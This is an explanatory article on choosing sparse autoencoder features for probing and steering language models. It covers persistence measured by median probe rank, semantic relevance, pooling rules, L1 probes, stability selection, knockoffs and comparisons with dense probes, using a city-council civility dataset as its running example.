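# Sparse autoencoder features for probing and intervening on language models: persistence and semantic relevance

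## Sparse autoencoder features, probes and the two selection criteria

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a few active features out of many thousands. Each learned feature is zero on most text and positive on the rest, and people can often name what the text that activates it has in common, such as insults, the Golden Gate Bridge or errors in code. Researchers fit simple classifiers that predict a property of a text from these features, to find out where the model represents that property. They also raise or lower features while the model runs to change what it writes.

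In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) study how texts affect readers, which requires versions of a text that differ mainly in one respect. To produce these versions, they search a labelled set of texts for "the most persistent and semantically relevant SAE features" and then edit those features.

Martin and Venugopal (2026), in *Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech*, transcribed more than 25,000 city council meetings from 115 California cities between 2015 and 2024. For one of their datasets, Feldman and colleagues take statements that members of the public made at such meetings, each labeled 1 for highly civil or 0 for highly uncivil, and look for the aspects of speech that distinguish the two. Civility here is a concept, a property that a person has in mind. An SAE need not contain a unit for civility.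 It may contain units for insults, thanks or sarcasm, and someone has to find out which of these matter.

### The residual stream and the trouble with neurons

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. In a transformer, the standard design, this vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the current vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Later layers can use what an early layer computes, such as the tone of a comment, only through the residual stream. In Google's Gemma 2 9B, the vector has 3,584 entries and passes through 42 layers (Cho,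 Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*).

There is no reason to expect any one of those entries to stand for rudeness. Rotating the whole space, and the layers' weights to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. The neurons inside a layer don't reliably stand for single concepts either, although they seem more likely to. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text.

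The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. These combinations overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few properties are present at once.

Bricken and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by training a model whose neurons rarely fire together, but they abandoned the approach. A small calculation of theirs shows why. In their example, a model has a single on-off neuron, and four equally likely situations, A, B, C and D, each call for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model predicts perfectly in A and has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower loss of ln 2, about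 0.69. Training on next-token prediction can therefore favour neurons that mix concepts even without superposition, so researchers have to separate the concepts after training.

### A wide, sparse code

In the autumn of 2023 Bricken and colleagues and *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) put forward the same remedy. Look for a large set of directions such that a weighted sum of just a few of them rebuilds any given activation. The set is a dictionary, and an SAE learns it from examples. In the notation of Feldman and colleagues, *a* is an activation vector with *d* entries, and the SAE computes

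z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder, which multiplies the activation by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies a function σ that sets most entries to zero. The result *z* has one entry per feature, and the features far outnumber the *d* dimensions of the activation. Feldman and colleagues use dictionaries with roughly 16,000 or 131,000 features. The second line is the decoder. Each feature has a decoder direction, which is one column of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its entry in *z*, sums the results, and adds a bias to get *â*. The difference *a* − *â* is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild.

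For example, a toy dictionary can fit three features into two-dimensional activations. The features are insults, thanks and noise complaints, and their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced evenly around a circle. The rows of the encoder are the same three directions, all biases are zero, and σ replaces negative numbers with zero. For the activation *a* = (2.1, 0.1), the encoder's products are 2.1, −0.96 and −1.14, so *z* = (2.1, 0, 0) and only the insults feature is active. The decoder returns *â* = (2.1, 0), leaving a small reconstruction error of (0, 0.1).

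The three features fit in two dimensions because only one was active. If a speaker insults and thanks the council at once, with both features at strength 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). Its dot products with the three feature directions are about 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the SAE recovers each active feature at half its true strength. If all three features are active at strength 1, their directions sum to zero and the SAE can't recover any of them.

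Training therefore has to enforce sparsity. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, do it with a penalty. Averaged over many activations, they minimise

‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

where dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature *i* and λ sets the price of activity. The factor ‖dᵢ‖ closes a loophole: without it, the SAE could shrink every activation, lengthen every direction to compensate, and produce the same output at almost no penalty. The two terms pull against each other. As Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, explain, a high price loses information about the activation, and a low one gives a denser code that is harder to interpret. The penalty also distorts the values that survive. In the toy case with λ = 0.2, the best value for the insults feature is 2.0, although the true strength is 2.1, because the saving on the penalty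 outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction.

The three common choices of σ differ mainly in how they handle this.

- ReLU keeps every positive value, sets negative ones to zero, and leaves the rest of the work to the penalty.
- TopK keeps the *k* largest values for each token and discards the others. Since *k* fixes the sparsity, the loss needs only its reconstruction term, as the formulas in *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) make plain.
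- JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced for SAEs, passes a value through unchanged if it lies above a learned threshold and sets it to zero otherwise.

The first demonstrations used small models, such as the one-layer model with 512 neurons that Bricken and colleagues studied. Eight months later, Templeton and colleagues showed that the method also worked on a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

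Their results also show that the features an SAE finds depend on the dictionary's width. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Even the largest had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, though the model could list them all. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) stresses that researchers choose the width, while nobody knows how many features the model itself has. For that reason, some authors call the units of an SAE "latents" and reserve "feature" for whatever the model itself uses. So if a search finds no civility feature, the dictionary may have divided the concept among other units or missed it.

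### Probes, ablation and steering

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines a probe as a classifier trained to predict a property of a text from a model's internal representations. A linear probe does this with a weighted sum. Suppose the weights are −1.5 for insults, 0.8 for thanks and 0 for noise complaints, and the toy code (2.1, 0, 0) represents a whole comment. The sum is −3.15, which the logistic function converts into a 4% probability that the comment is civil. A sparse probe is a linear probe that takes SAE features as input and is trained in a way that pushes most of its weights to zero. A dense probe takes the model's raw activations as input. Both are separate from the language model, which never uses their output. A large weight means that a feature and a label are associated in one dataset, given the other features in the probe.

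Ablation removes a feature's contribution by subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation at one layer and letting the remaining layers run as usual. In the toy example, (2.1, 0.1) becomes (0, 0.1). This subtraction leaves the reconstruction error in place. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) warn in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* that feeding the model the decoder's output instead of the original activation deletes that error as well, so a change in the model's behaviour could come from either deletion. Cho and colleagues ablated features that respond to a single word and its variants, and recorded the model's score for that word as the next token. The score fell by a statistically significant margin in 178 of the 208 layers they tested, across seven model-SAE pairs.

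Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the activation, whether or not the feature was already active. Clamping, a close variant, fixes the feature at a chosen value. Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Feldman and colleagues give an example from the council data, in which a caller supports a ban on leaf blowers. They prompt Qwen2.5 7B, an open model, to answer as a council member and steer it with a feature labelled "Insults". Without steering, the reply thanks the caller and backs the ban. At a moderate strength, it is still courteous but argues that a ban would hurt businesses and homeowners. At a higher strength, it mocks the caller's "failed attempts at relevance". This is one run on one comment, so the middle reply may be an accident of sampling. Still,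 the council member's position changed at a lower strength than the tone did, and the label "Insults" gives no obvious reason to expect a change of position.

### What persistence and semantic relevance mean

Feldman and colleagues call a feature persistent if it ranks consistently high across sparse probes. They fit probes with different numbers of candidate features, from 16 up to 256, rank the features in each fit by the size of their weights, and take each feature's median rank. A feature that ranks 3rd, 2nd, 4th, 3rd and 5th has a median rank of 3, while one that ranks 1st twice and then 40th, 55th and 60th has a median rank of 40. They use the median because a sparse probe's weights are biased and depend on the number of candidate features, which makes the ranking from any single fit unreliable. Persistence measures how reliably a feature helps classify the examples in one labelled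 dataset, not what the feature means.

The researchers judge the second criterion, semantic relevance, without a numerical score. They look up the features on Neuronpedia, a public website with short descriptions of SAE features, and pick by hand those that are both persistent and clearly aligned with a core aspect of the concept. They deliberately leave this choice to human judgement because which aspect of civility deserves an experiment is a scientific question that a classifier cannot settle. But they compare the concept only with each feature's label, and at this stage they assume, without checking, that the label fits the feature.

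A feature can easily meet one criterion and fail the other. If uncivil comments cluster in debates about rent control, a feature that responds to talk of landlords would persist, ranking high across repeated fits of the probe, even though its label has nothing to do with civility. If the dictionary spreads insults over a dozen narrow features, each is semantically relevant, but different fits can rely on different ones, so none may persist.

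Other authors use "persistence" and related terms for different properties. Cho and colleagues use it when a matching feature appears in another layer. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) uses "stable" for features that reappear when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. Recurrence is a better name for both. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) mean persistence across tokens: after a feature fires, the activations on later tokens stay aligned with its direction for a while. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) also studies persistence across tokens, and measures how long a feature's episodes of activity last. A feature for the word "shame" could be active for only one token at a time, exist in only one dictionary, and still have the best median rank on the council data.

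### Four claims about one feature

If the "Insults" feature meets both criteria, a researcher might make four kinds of claim about it, each of which needs different evidence. In a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for each kind of claim from weak to strong. The table applies their standards to the council meetings.

| Claim | For the "Insults" feature | Evidence that would support it |
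|---|---|---|
| The feature predicts a label | Comments on which it is active tend to have the label "uncivil" | Accuracy on comments outside the training data, a comparison with a dense probe, and checks that topic or city does not explain the result |
| Its description is right | It responds to insults and to little else | Correct forecasts of where it fires on new text, including hard cases such as a speaker who quotes an insult in order to object to it |
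| Editing it changes behaviour | Raising it makes the model's replies more insulting | Replies under other edits of the same size, and a record of what else changed |
| The unedited model relies on it | When the model answers a rude comment normally, its computation runs through this feature | Interventions that leave the reconstruction error intact, matched pairs of civil and uncivil comments, and tests of other routes to the same output |

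Either of the first two claims can be true without the other. People who attack a council tend to address it directly, so a feature that responds to "you" and "your" could predict incivility very well even if it were mislabelled "insults". A correctly labelled feature can also be a weak predictor, for example if it fires only on insults but misses nine in ten of them. Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity (when the feature is active, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the feature is active), and they found sensitivity much harder to measure.

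Identifying what a feature responds to does not show how it affects the model's output, so that needs a separate experiment. Templeton and colleagues found a feature that fired on misspelt variable names, division by zero and invalid inputs in several programming languages, but not on typos in English prose. They took this as evidence only that the feature responds to bugs, so they clamped it to test its effect. Clamping it to a high value on correct code made the model produce an invented error message. Clamping it to a low value on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have given without the bug. The feature's effect matched its description, which training did not guarantee, because an SAE is trained without information about how its features affect the model's output.

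Reliance is the hardest of the four to establish, because an edit can succeed through a path that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) in which the direction under study had two parts. One correlated with the concept but had no connection to the output, and the other could change the output but was normally inactive. The edit carried the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the model's answer through a path that the original computation had not used. A failed edit can also mislead, because ablating a feature that the model uses may change nothing if another feature does the same work.

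How much of this a researcher has to prove depends on the purpose. Feldman and colleagues want texts to show to people, so the third claim is enough, provided that the edit changes little else or the analysis can correct for what else it changes. A researcher who wants to know how the language model itself distinguishes civil from uncivil comments needs the fourth claim. For that purpose, a feature with a good median rank and a fitting label is a candidate to test.

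## Ranking features with sparse probes and measuring persistence

Feldman and colleagues use labelled texts from three datasets to rank candidate features. The first dataset is the council comments. The second is US political advertisements, labelled 1 for a Republican politician and 0 for a Democratic one. The third is Reddit comments on news articles, labelled 1 if they discriminate against an out-group and 0 if they support it. Three language models process the texts, with SAEs at an early, a middle and a late layer of each. This gives 27 combinations of dataset, model and layer, and the researchers keep three features for each.

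### Filters

Most of the dictionary drops out before any probe sees it. Feldman and colleagues remove four kinds of feature:

- features whose Neuronpedia description contains a word such as "punctuation", "code" or "math";
- features active in more than 1% of the training data;
- features active in more than 70% of the texts under study;
- features with zero variance, such as those that never fire on these texts.

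Feldman and colleagues adapted the list from *Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025), which uses SAE features instead of words to find the topics of a text collection. According to that paper, the 1% rule applies to the SAE's training data, which is general text. A feature for municipal government therefore passes the 1% rule because it is rare in general text, but fails the 70% rule because it is active in nearly every council comment. Zheng and colleagues used a cutoff of 90% instead of 70%, and had a language model read the descriptions, while Feldman and colleagues search them for keywords. Zheng and colleagues call the filtering crucial because their topic models did poorly without it.

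The filters can remove features that matter for a study of civility. Exclamation marks may well be part of what makes a comment uncivil, but the punctuation filter would remove a feature for them. The 70% rule depends only on whether a feature is active, not how strongly, so it also removes a feature that is weakly active in every comment and very active in the rude ones. The keyword search relies on descriptions that nobody has checked yet.

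### From tokens to one score per document

An SAE produces a set of activations for every token, while a label belongs to a whole comment. Pooling reduces each feature's activations to one value per comment. In a 200-token comment, for example, it turns the insults feature's 200 values into one. Feldman and colleagues do not specify their pooling rule, although the choice can determine which features look important. Suppose a 200-token comment contains one insult, in the middle, and has an irritated tone throughout.

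| | Insults feature | Irritated-tone feature |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6 on one token, 0 on the rest | 0.5 on every token |
| Last token | 0 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 0.03 | 0.5 |
| Maximum | 6 | 0.5 |

The argument for using the last token is that only it has access to the whole text in a model that reads from left to right, as *Follow the Features* (2026) notes. But the insults feature may no longer be active there, and the model may represent the comment's rudeness with another feature or not at all. Taking the mean over all tokens dilutes brief activations. Taking the maximum ignores how often a feature fires, so one spurious activation counts as much as a long run of insults, and longer texts have more chances to produce one. If a feature misfires on one token in 200, its maximum is above zero in 39% of 100-token comments and 78% of 300-token comments. If angry speakers also talk longer,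 that feature will look like a sign of incivility.

Other rules combine thresholds with sums or counts. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, add up each feature's activations over the text and record only whether the total exceeds 1. Zheng and colleagues count the tokens on which a feature exceeds the 80th percentile of its own nonzero activations. This excludes weak, spurious activations, but the count still grows with text length.

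*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026), the largest comparison, tests 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models. It uses AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random positive text a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Using the last token gave an average of 0.764, and the best rule, which averages over windows of the text, gave 0.780. The gap is small partly because six of the concepts were so easy that every rule scored above 0.90. On the six concepts of medium difficulty, which include toxicity, deference and frustration and are the most similar to civility, the gap was between 0.042 and 0.113.

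Other results for the maximum are mixed. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which scores sentences for environmental, social and governance content, the maximum was the best rule for two of the three tasks, and the last token was best for the third. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), the maximum was worse than the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. But the researchers had estimated the direction from last tokens and then applied it to every token, so the lower scores may only show that such a direction does not transfer to other tokens.

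It is unclear how much of this carries over to SAE features, because Agarwal pools raw activations. The largest value of an insults feature marks the strongest insult in the text, whereas the largest value of a raw coordinate has no obvious meaning because the coordinate itself has none. *Follow the Features* found a small advantage for the last token over the mean when pooling SAE features, but the task was choosing examples for training a model, which is quite different from detecting rudeness. It is sensible to rank the features under two or three pooling rules and to distrust any feature that ranks highly under only one.

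### The gap between the classes

With one score per feature and comment, Feldman and colleagues convert each feature to z-scores: they subtract its mean over the dataset and divide by its standard deviation. For each feature φ they then compute the gap between the two classes,

Δ_φ = | E[Z_φ | Y = 1] − E[Z_φ | Y = 0] |

where Z_φ is the z-score and Y the label. They keep the *k* features with the largest gaps, for *k* = 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256.

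Without z-scores, features with large activations would dominate the ranking. Converting to z-scores also favours rare features. Suppose half the comments are uncivil and every feature is either off or on at a fixed strength. An insults feature is on in 20% of the uncivil comments and none of the civil ones, and a "you" feature is on in 60% and 40%. Both differ by 20 percentage points. Dividing by the standard deviations, 0.3 for the insults feature and 0.5 for the "you" feature, gives Δ values of 0.67 and 0.40, so the insults feature ranks higher. That seems right for civility, but the same calculation also raises the rank of a feature for a street name that a few angry residents mentioned.

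Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had used nearly the same method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but with raw activations instead of z-scores and only the last token of each text. They chose *k* = 16 for easy interpretation and *k* = 128 for accuracy.

The gap is computed for one feature at a time, so the procedure can discard features that matter only in combination. For example, a feature for quoting another person might be equally common in civil and uncivil comments. Its Δ would then be near zero, and the procedure would exclude it from the probe, even though a probe with both this feature and the insults feature could give less weight to insults that the speaker only quotes.

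### The sparse probe

For each *k*, Feldman and colleagues fit a logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a charge on the absolute size of the weights. If yᵢ is +1 for a civil comment and −1 for an uncivil one, and xᵢ holds the comment's *k* scores, the fit minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(β₀ + xᵢ·β))) + λ Σⱼ |βⱼ|

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct labels. The second term adds λ for every unit of absolute weight, however small the weight already is. A feature's weight therefore stays at exactly zero if increasing its size would reduce the first term by less than λ per unit, which makes the probe sparse. The researchers choose λ by cross-validation. For each candidate value, they divide the data into parts, fit the probe on all but one, and score it on the part left out, repeating this until each part has been left out once. They keep the λ with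 the best average score and then rank the features by |β|.

The penalty also biases the weights that remain nonzero. In the simplest case, a linear regression with uncorrelated features, it shrinks every weight by the same amount, stopping at zero. If the unpenalised weights are 1.5, 0.8 and 0.3 and the penalty subtracts 0.4, they become 1.1, 0.4 and 0. The strongest feature was less than twice as important as the next but now appears almost three times as important, and the weakest appears irrelevant. The order is still correct in this case, but correlation between features can change it.

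If two features always have the same value, perhaps because the dictionary has two units for insults, the prediction depends only on the sum of their weights. So does the penalty, as long as both weights have the same sign. Weights of 1.2 and 0, 0.6 and 0.6, and 0 and 1.2 are therefore equally good solutions. With an even split, both features could rank below a third feature that has a weight of 0.8 but carries less information about civility.

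When two features are similar but not identical, chance variation in the data determines which one a sparse probe selects. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this in a simple setting for the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty. In their setting, an outcome depends on a hidden variable and, more weakly, on an observed one, and the researcher has two equally good noisy copies of the hidden variable. As the penalty falls, one of the copies enters the model first, each with equal probability. The observed variable enters next, before the other copy, which now adds little. A low weight can therefore mean either that a feature is uninformative or that the probe selected a near-duplicate first.

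The ranking also discards the sign of the weight, as Δ does. Feldman and colleagues steer replies to the political advertisements with features that include one whose description mentions Marxism and Leninism. That feature's rank would be the same whether it indicated Democratic advertisements or Republican ones that accuse their opponents of Marxism. A feature could have a large positive weight in one fit and a large negative weight in the next and still count as persistent.

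### The median rank

A feature's persistence is its median rank over the five fits. Three invented features show how the measure behaves.

| Feature | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | k = 256 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Sarcasm | 3 | 1 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 9 |
| Thanks | absent | 4 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 8 or 10 |

The insults feature is persistent under any interpretation. The sarcasm feature ranks well among few candidates but falls as more are added, probably because some of the added features, such as those for rhetorical questions or mock praise, serve the same purpose better. The median hides this decline because it ignores the order of the ranks, so 14, 20, 9, 1 and 3 would also give 9. It can also be unaffected by two bad results out of five. A feature with ranks 1, 1, 1, 120 and 240 has a median of 1 even though it ranks very low in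 the two largest fits.

The thanks feature has the 20th largest gap, so it is missing from the smallest fit, which includes only 16 features. If the researcher leaves that fit out, the feature's ranks are 4, 6, 10 and 15, and its median of 8 places it above sarcasm. If the researcher instead ranks it 17th in that fit, its median rises to 10 and it falls below sarcasm. The same problem arises for every feature that enters a fit and gets a weight of exactly zero, because all of these tie for last place. Feldman and colleagues do not state which convention they use. The choice hardly affects the top of the list, but it can reorder the middle, where someone looking for a particular aspect of civility may well be choosing a feature.

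### Why agreement between the five fits is weak evidence

The five fits are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than five separate confirmations would be. The candidate sets are nested (the top 16 features are all in the top 32, those are all in the top 64, and so on), and every fit uses the same comments with the same labels. If chance favoured one of two similar insults features in these comments, it did so in all five fits, and that feature can look persistent while the other looks useless. A new sample of comments might reverse the result.

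Noise alone can get a feature selected in the same way. Suppose there are 1,000 comments, half of them civil, and 10,000 features that have nothing to do with civility. If their z-scores behave like independent normal noise, each Δ has a standard error of about 0.06, and the largest of the 10,000 gaps will be around 0.25. The "you" feature in the example above, which reflects a real difference, had a gap of 0.40. This calculation is rough because real SAE features are mostly zero, but the problem does not depend on the details. If fewer than 256 features truly differ between the classes, the largest fit must include some that do not.

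Cross-validation does not fix this if the features were chosen beforehand on the full dataset, because the held-out comments already influenced that choice. It also selects for accurate prediction, and a probe can predict well even if it includes a few useless features with small weights. In *Stability Selection*, Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) used 115 samples of a bacterium, with measurements of the activity of 4,088 genes and the rate of vitamin production in each. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that the 4,082 shuffled genes carried no information about production. The lasso with a cross-validated penalty still included 14 of the shuffled genes.

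### Stability selection

Stability selection changes the data between fits. The researcher draws a random half of the samples, runs the lasso over a range of penalties, notes which variables it selects at each penalty, and repeats this many times. A variable's selection probability at a given penalty is the share of subsamples in which it is selected. Variables whose highest selection probability reaches a cutoff π count as stable. In the gene data, the first four variables to stand out were all unshuffled. With a version that also randomises the penalty on each variable, all six unshuffled genes came ahead of any shuffled gene.

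Common settings are 100 subsamples and a cutoff between 0.6 and 0.9, according to *Controlling false discoveries in high-dimensional situations* (2014). With *p* variables, of which the procedure selects *q* on average in a subsample, Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that the expected number V of falsely selected variables satisfies

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) p)

For 10,000 SAE features, 50 selections per subsample and a cutoff of 0.9, the bound on the expected number of false selections is about 0.3, so most repetitions of the study would give none. At a cutoff of 0.6, the bound is 1.25. Each subsample of the council data has to go through the whole procedure, including the choice of the top *k* by Δ. If someone first picks 256 features on the full data and subsamples only afterwards, noise has already influenced which features are counted.

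The proof makes the mild assumption that the selection does no worse than random guessing. It also assumes that the noise variables are exchangeable, which means roughly that each is equally likely to be selected. SAE features are unlikely to meet the second assumption. For example, a feature for addressing someone directly may add nothing once the insults are known, but it correlates with them and so gets selected far more often than a feature for recipes. Shah and Samworth (2011), in *Variable selection with error control*, split the data into pairs of non-overlapping halves, and *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that their error bounds need neither assumption.

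Near-duplicates cause the opposite problem. On fixed data, the same one tends to be selected every time, but on changing subsamples the choice varies, and with ten equally good copies each is selected in about a tenth of the runs. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 observations of 100 variables: ten close copies of one strong hidden signal, ten weak signals and 80 noise variables. Many of the weak signals were selected more often than the copies, although any single copy would have predicted better. They recommend grouping highly correlated variables and counting how often at least one member of the group is selected. The group is probably the right unit anyway for a dictionary that spreads insults over a dozen features, since the researcher wants to know whether insults matter and can decide later which feature to edit.

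### Knockoffs

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compares every feature with a decoy, called a knockoff, instead of refitting on subsamples. Knockoffs have the same correlations as the original features but carry no information about the label beyond what the originals carry. Shuffled copies would not work as decoys because shuffling removes the correlations between features. A useless feature that correlates with insults can get some weight as a proxy for them, while its shuffled copy could not, so the useless feature would wrongly appear informative. A knockoff keeps the correlation and can serve as a proxy equally well.

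The researcher fits one L1 logistic regression on the originals and knockoffs together and computes, for each feature, W = |β| − |β̃|, the weight of the original minus that of its knockoff. For a useless feature, W is as likely to be negative as positive. So the number of features with W at or below −t gives an estimate of how many useless ones lie at or above t. The procedure selects everything above the smallest t for which

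(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and this keeps the false discovery rate, the expected share of useless features among those selected, at or below q. Because the numerator is at least 1, a target of q = 0.1 requires at least ten selections. If only four features track civility, the procedure can return nothing, or those four with at least six others.

Enkhbayar applied this to sentiment in 4,096 sentences from film reviews, using a small model, Pythia-70M, and an SAE with 32,768 features. Estimating the correlations of so many features would have required far more sentences, so he kept the 512 with the highest average activation. At q = 0.1, the procedure selected 129 of these, with a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 features had a W of −0.158 or lower.

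He concludes that a quarter of the features carry real information about sentiment and that the rest are noise or spurious correlation. The claim about the rest does not follow, because the method limits false selections but does not measure how many informative features it missed. For example, two informative near-duplicates may both fall short because they share the weight. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) makes the same point about stability selection, which does not show that the excluded features are uninformative. The 10% is an average over repeated datasets, so the share of useless features among these particular 129 could be higher.

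A more serious doubt is whether the decoys resemble the real features closely enough. The guarantee holds if the researcher knows the joint distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian. One of his top features is active on only 5% of the sentences, while a Gaussian decoy for it is nonzero on practically all of them, so the decoy is a poor imitation. It is unknown how far the true error rate departs from 10% as a result.

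Preselecting the 512 features without using the labels leaves the guarantee intact, but preselecting by Δ would not. However, the label-free preselection produces a very different pool of candidates. The feature with the highest W is active on 74% of the sentences, so the 70% rule of Feldman and colleagues would have removed it before any probe was fitted.

Stability selection limits the expected number of false selections, and knockoffs limit their expected share of all selections. The median rank has no error guarantee. It measures only whether a feature keeps its place as competing features are added, but a researcher could compute it on many random halves of the data to get some of the benefit of both.

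### Confounded features

All of these methods count a feature as a success if its association with the label is real, whatever the reason for it. In one dataset used by Kantamneni and colleagues, the task is to distinguish text written by ChatGPT from text written by people. A single feature reaches an AUROC of 0.82, and it fires mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The probe reads only the last token, and the AI texts more often end in a full stop, while the human texts more often end in a space. Such a feature could rank first in every fit, on every subsample, and beat its knockoff every time, because the association comes from how the dataset was assembled rather than from chance in sampling.

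The filters would have caught this feature, provided its description mentions punctuation. They would miss the landlord feature whose rank comes from debates about rent control, as well as features that are correct but too narrow. Kantamneni and colleagues found one such narrow feature, which detects the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When they translated the sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature responds to the English words.

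Even if a feature has no such flaw, we know only that it varies with the label. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) point out in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that class-mean gaps, correlations and probe weights all depend only on observed activations and labels. Controlling errors in feature selection therefore doesn't test the effect of editing a feature.

Confounding by topic or place is easier to address because it requires different data but no new statistical methods. With the council comments, a researcher could rank the features separately in several groups of cities and take each feature's median rank. A feature that ranks high only because of one city's dispute over a housing project would then fall out of the top ranks. A feature that tracks rent control would still rank high if tenants are angry about it everywhere. To remove it, the researcher would have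 to compare civil and uncivil comments on the same agenda item.

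## Comparing feature probes with probes on the raw activations

A dense probe is trained on the raw activations, so it does not require an SAE. If it separates civil from uncivil comments at least as well as a probe on SAE features, the feature probe's accuracy is not a reason to use features.

### What a feature probe could lose or gain

The encoder computes the features from the activation, so they cannot carry information about a comment that the activation lacks. They can carry less. Take any linear probe on the reconstruction *â*, with weights *w*. Apart from a constant, its score is

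w · â = Σᵢ zᵢ (w · dᵢ)

which is also the score of a feature probe with weight w · dᵢ on feature *i*. A probe on the whole dictionary can therefore copy any linear probe on *â*, but it has no access to the reconstruction error. In the toy dictionary, the activation (2.1, 0.1) became the code (2.1, 0, 0), so the code is useless for a label that depends on the 0.1. A sparse probe gives up more, since it ignores all but a few features.

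In return, the encoder adds a nonlinearity, which lets a linear probe on the features learn some labels that a linear probe on the raw activation can't. Suppose the label is 1 for a comment that contains an insult, thanks or a noise complaint, and 0 for a comment that contains none of these and has activation (0, 0). The three toy directions sum to zero, so under any linear probe on the raw activation, their scores relative to the comment at (0, 0) also sum to zero. The three scores can't all be positive, so the probe can't separate the two classes. A feature probe with a weight of 1 on each feature separates them correctly.

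Features might also help when there are few labelled texts. A linear probe on the raw activations of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights to estimate, compared with 16 for a probe on 16 features. If the dictionary has a feature that closely matches the concept, a few examples may be enough to find it.

### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this advantage where they thought it most likely to appear. They collected 113 binary classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence entails another, and whether an athlete plays basketball. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B, and they replicated the main ones on Llama 3.1 8B.

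The researchers trained probes on the raw activations using five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. Several of these are nonlinear, so an SAE's nonlinearity alone would not guarantee better performance. For each task, the researchers picked the method that scored best on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. They then repeated this with feature probes added to the choices. This procedure simulates someone who can use any of the methods but must choose one without seeing the test data.

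| Setting | What varied | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing; up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Best method, with and without feature probes | Feature probes chosen for 14 of 113 tasks; average slightly lower |
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | Same | No meaningful gain at any size |
| Imbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | Same | No meaningful gain at any ratio |
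| Noisy labels | Up to half the training labels flipped | One feature probe against logistic regression | No meaningful gain at any noise level |
| Shifted data | Test texts altered in 8 tasks | One feature probe against logistic regression | Logistic regression better overall |

Adding feature probes as an option can lower the average because a feature probe sometimes does best on the validation data but worse on the test data. In the harder settings, the procedure chose feature probes for up to 40 tasks, but the average still did not improve. For noisy labels and shifted data, the validation data no longer resembled the test data and could not guide a choice, so the researchers compared two fixed methods instead.

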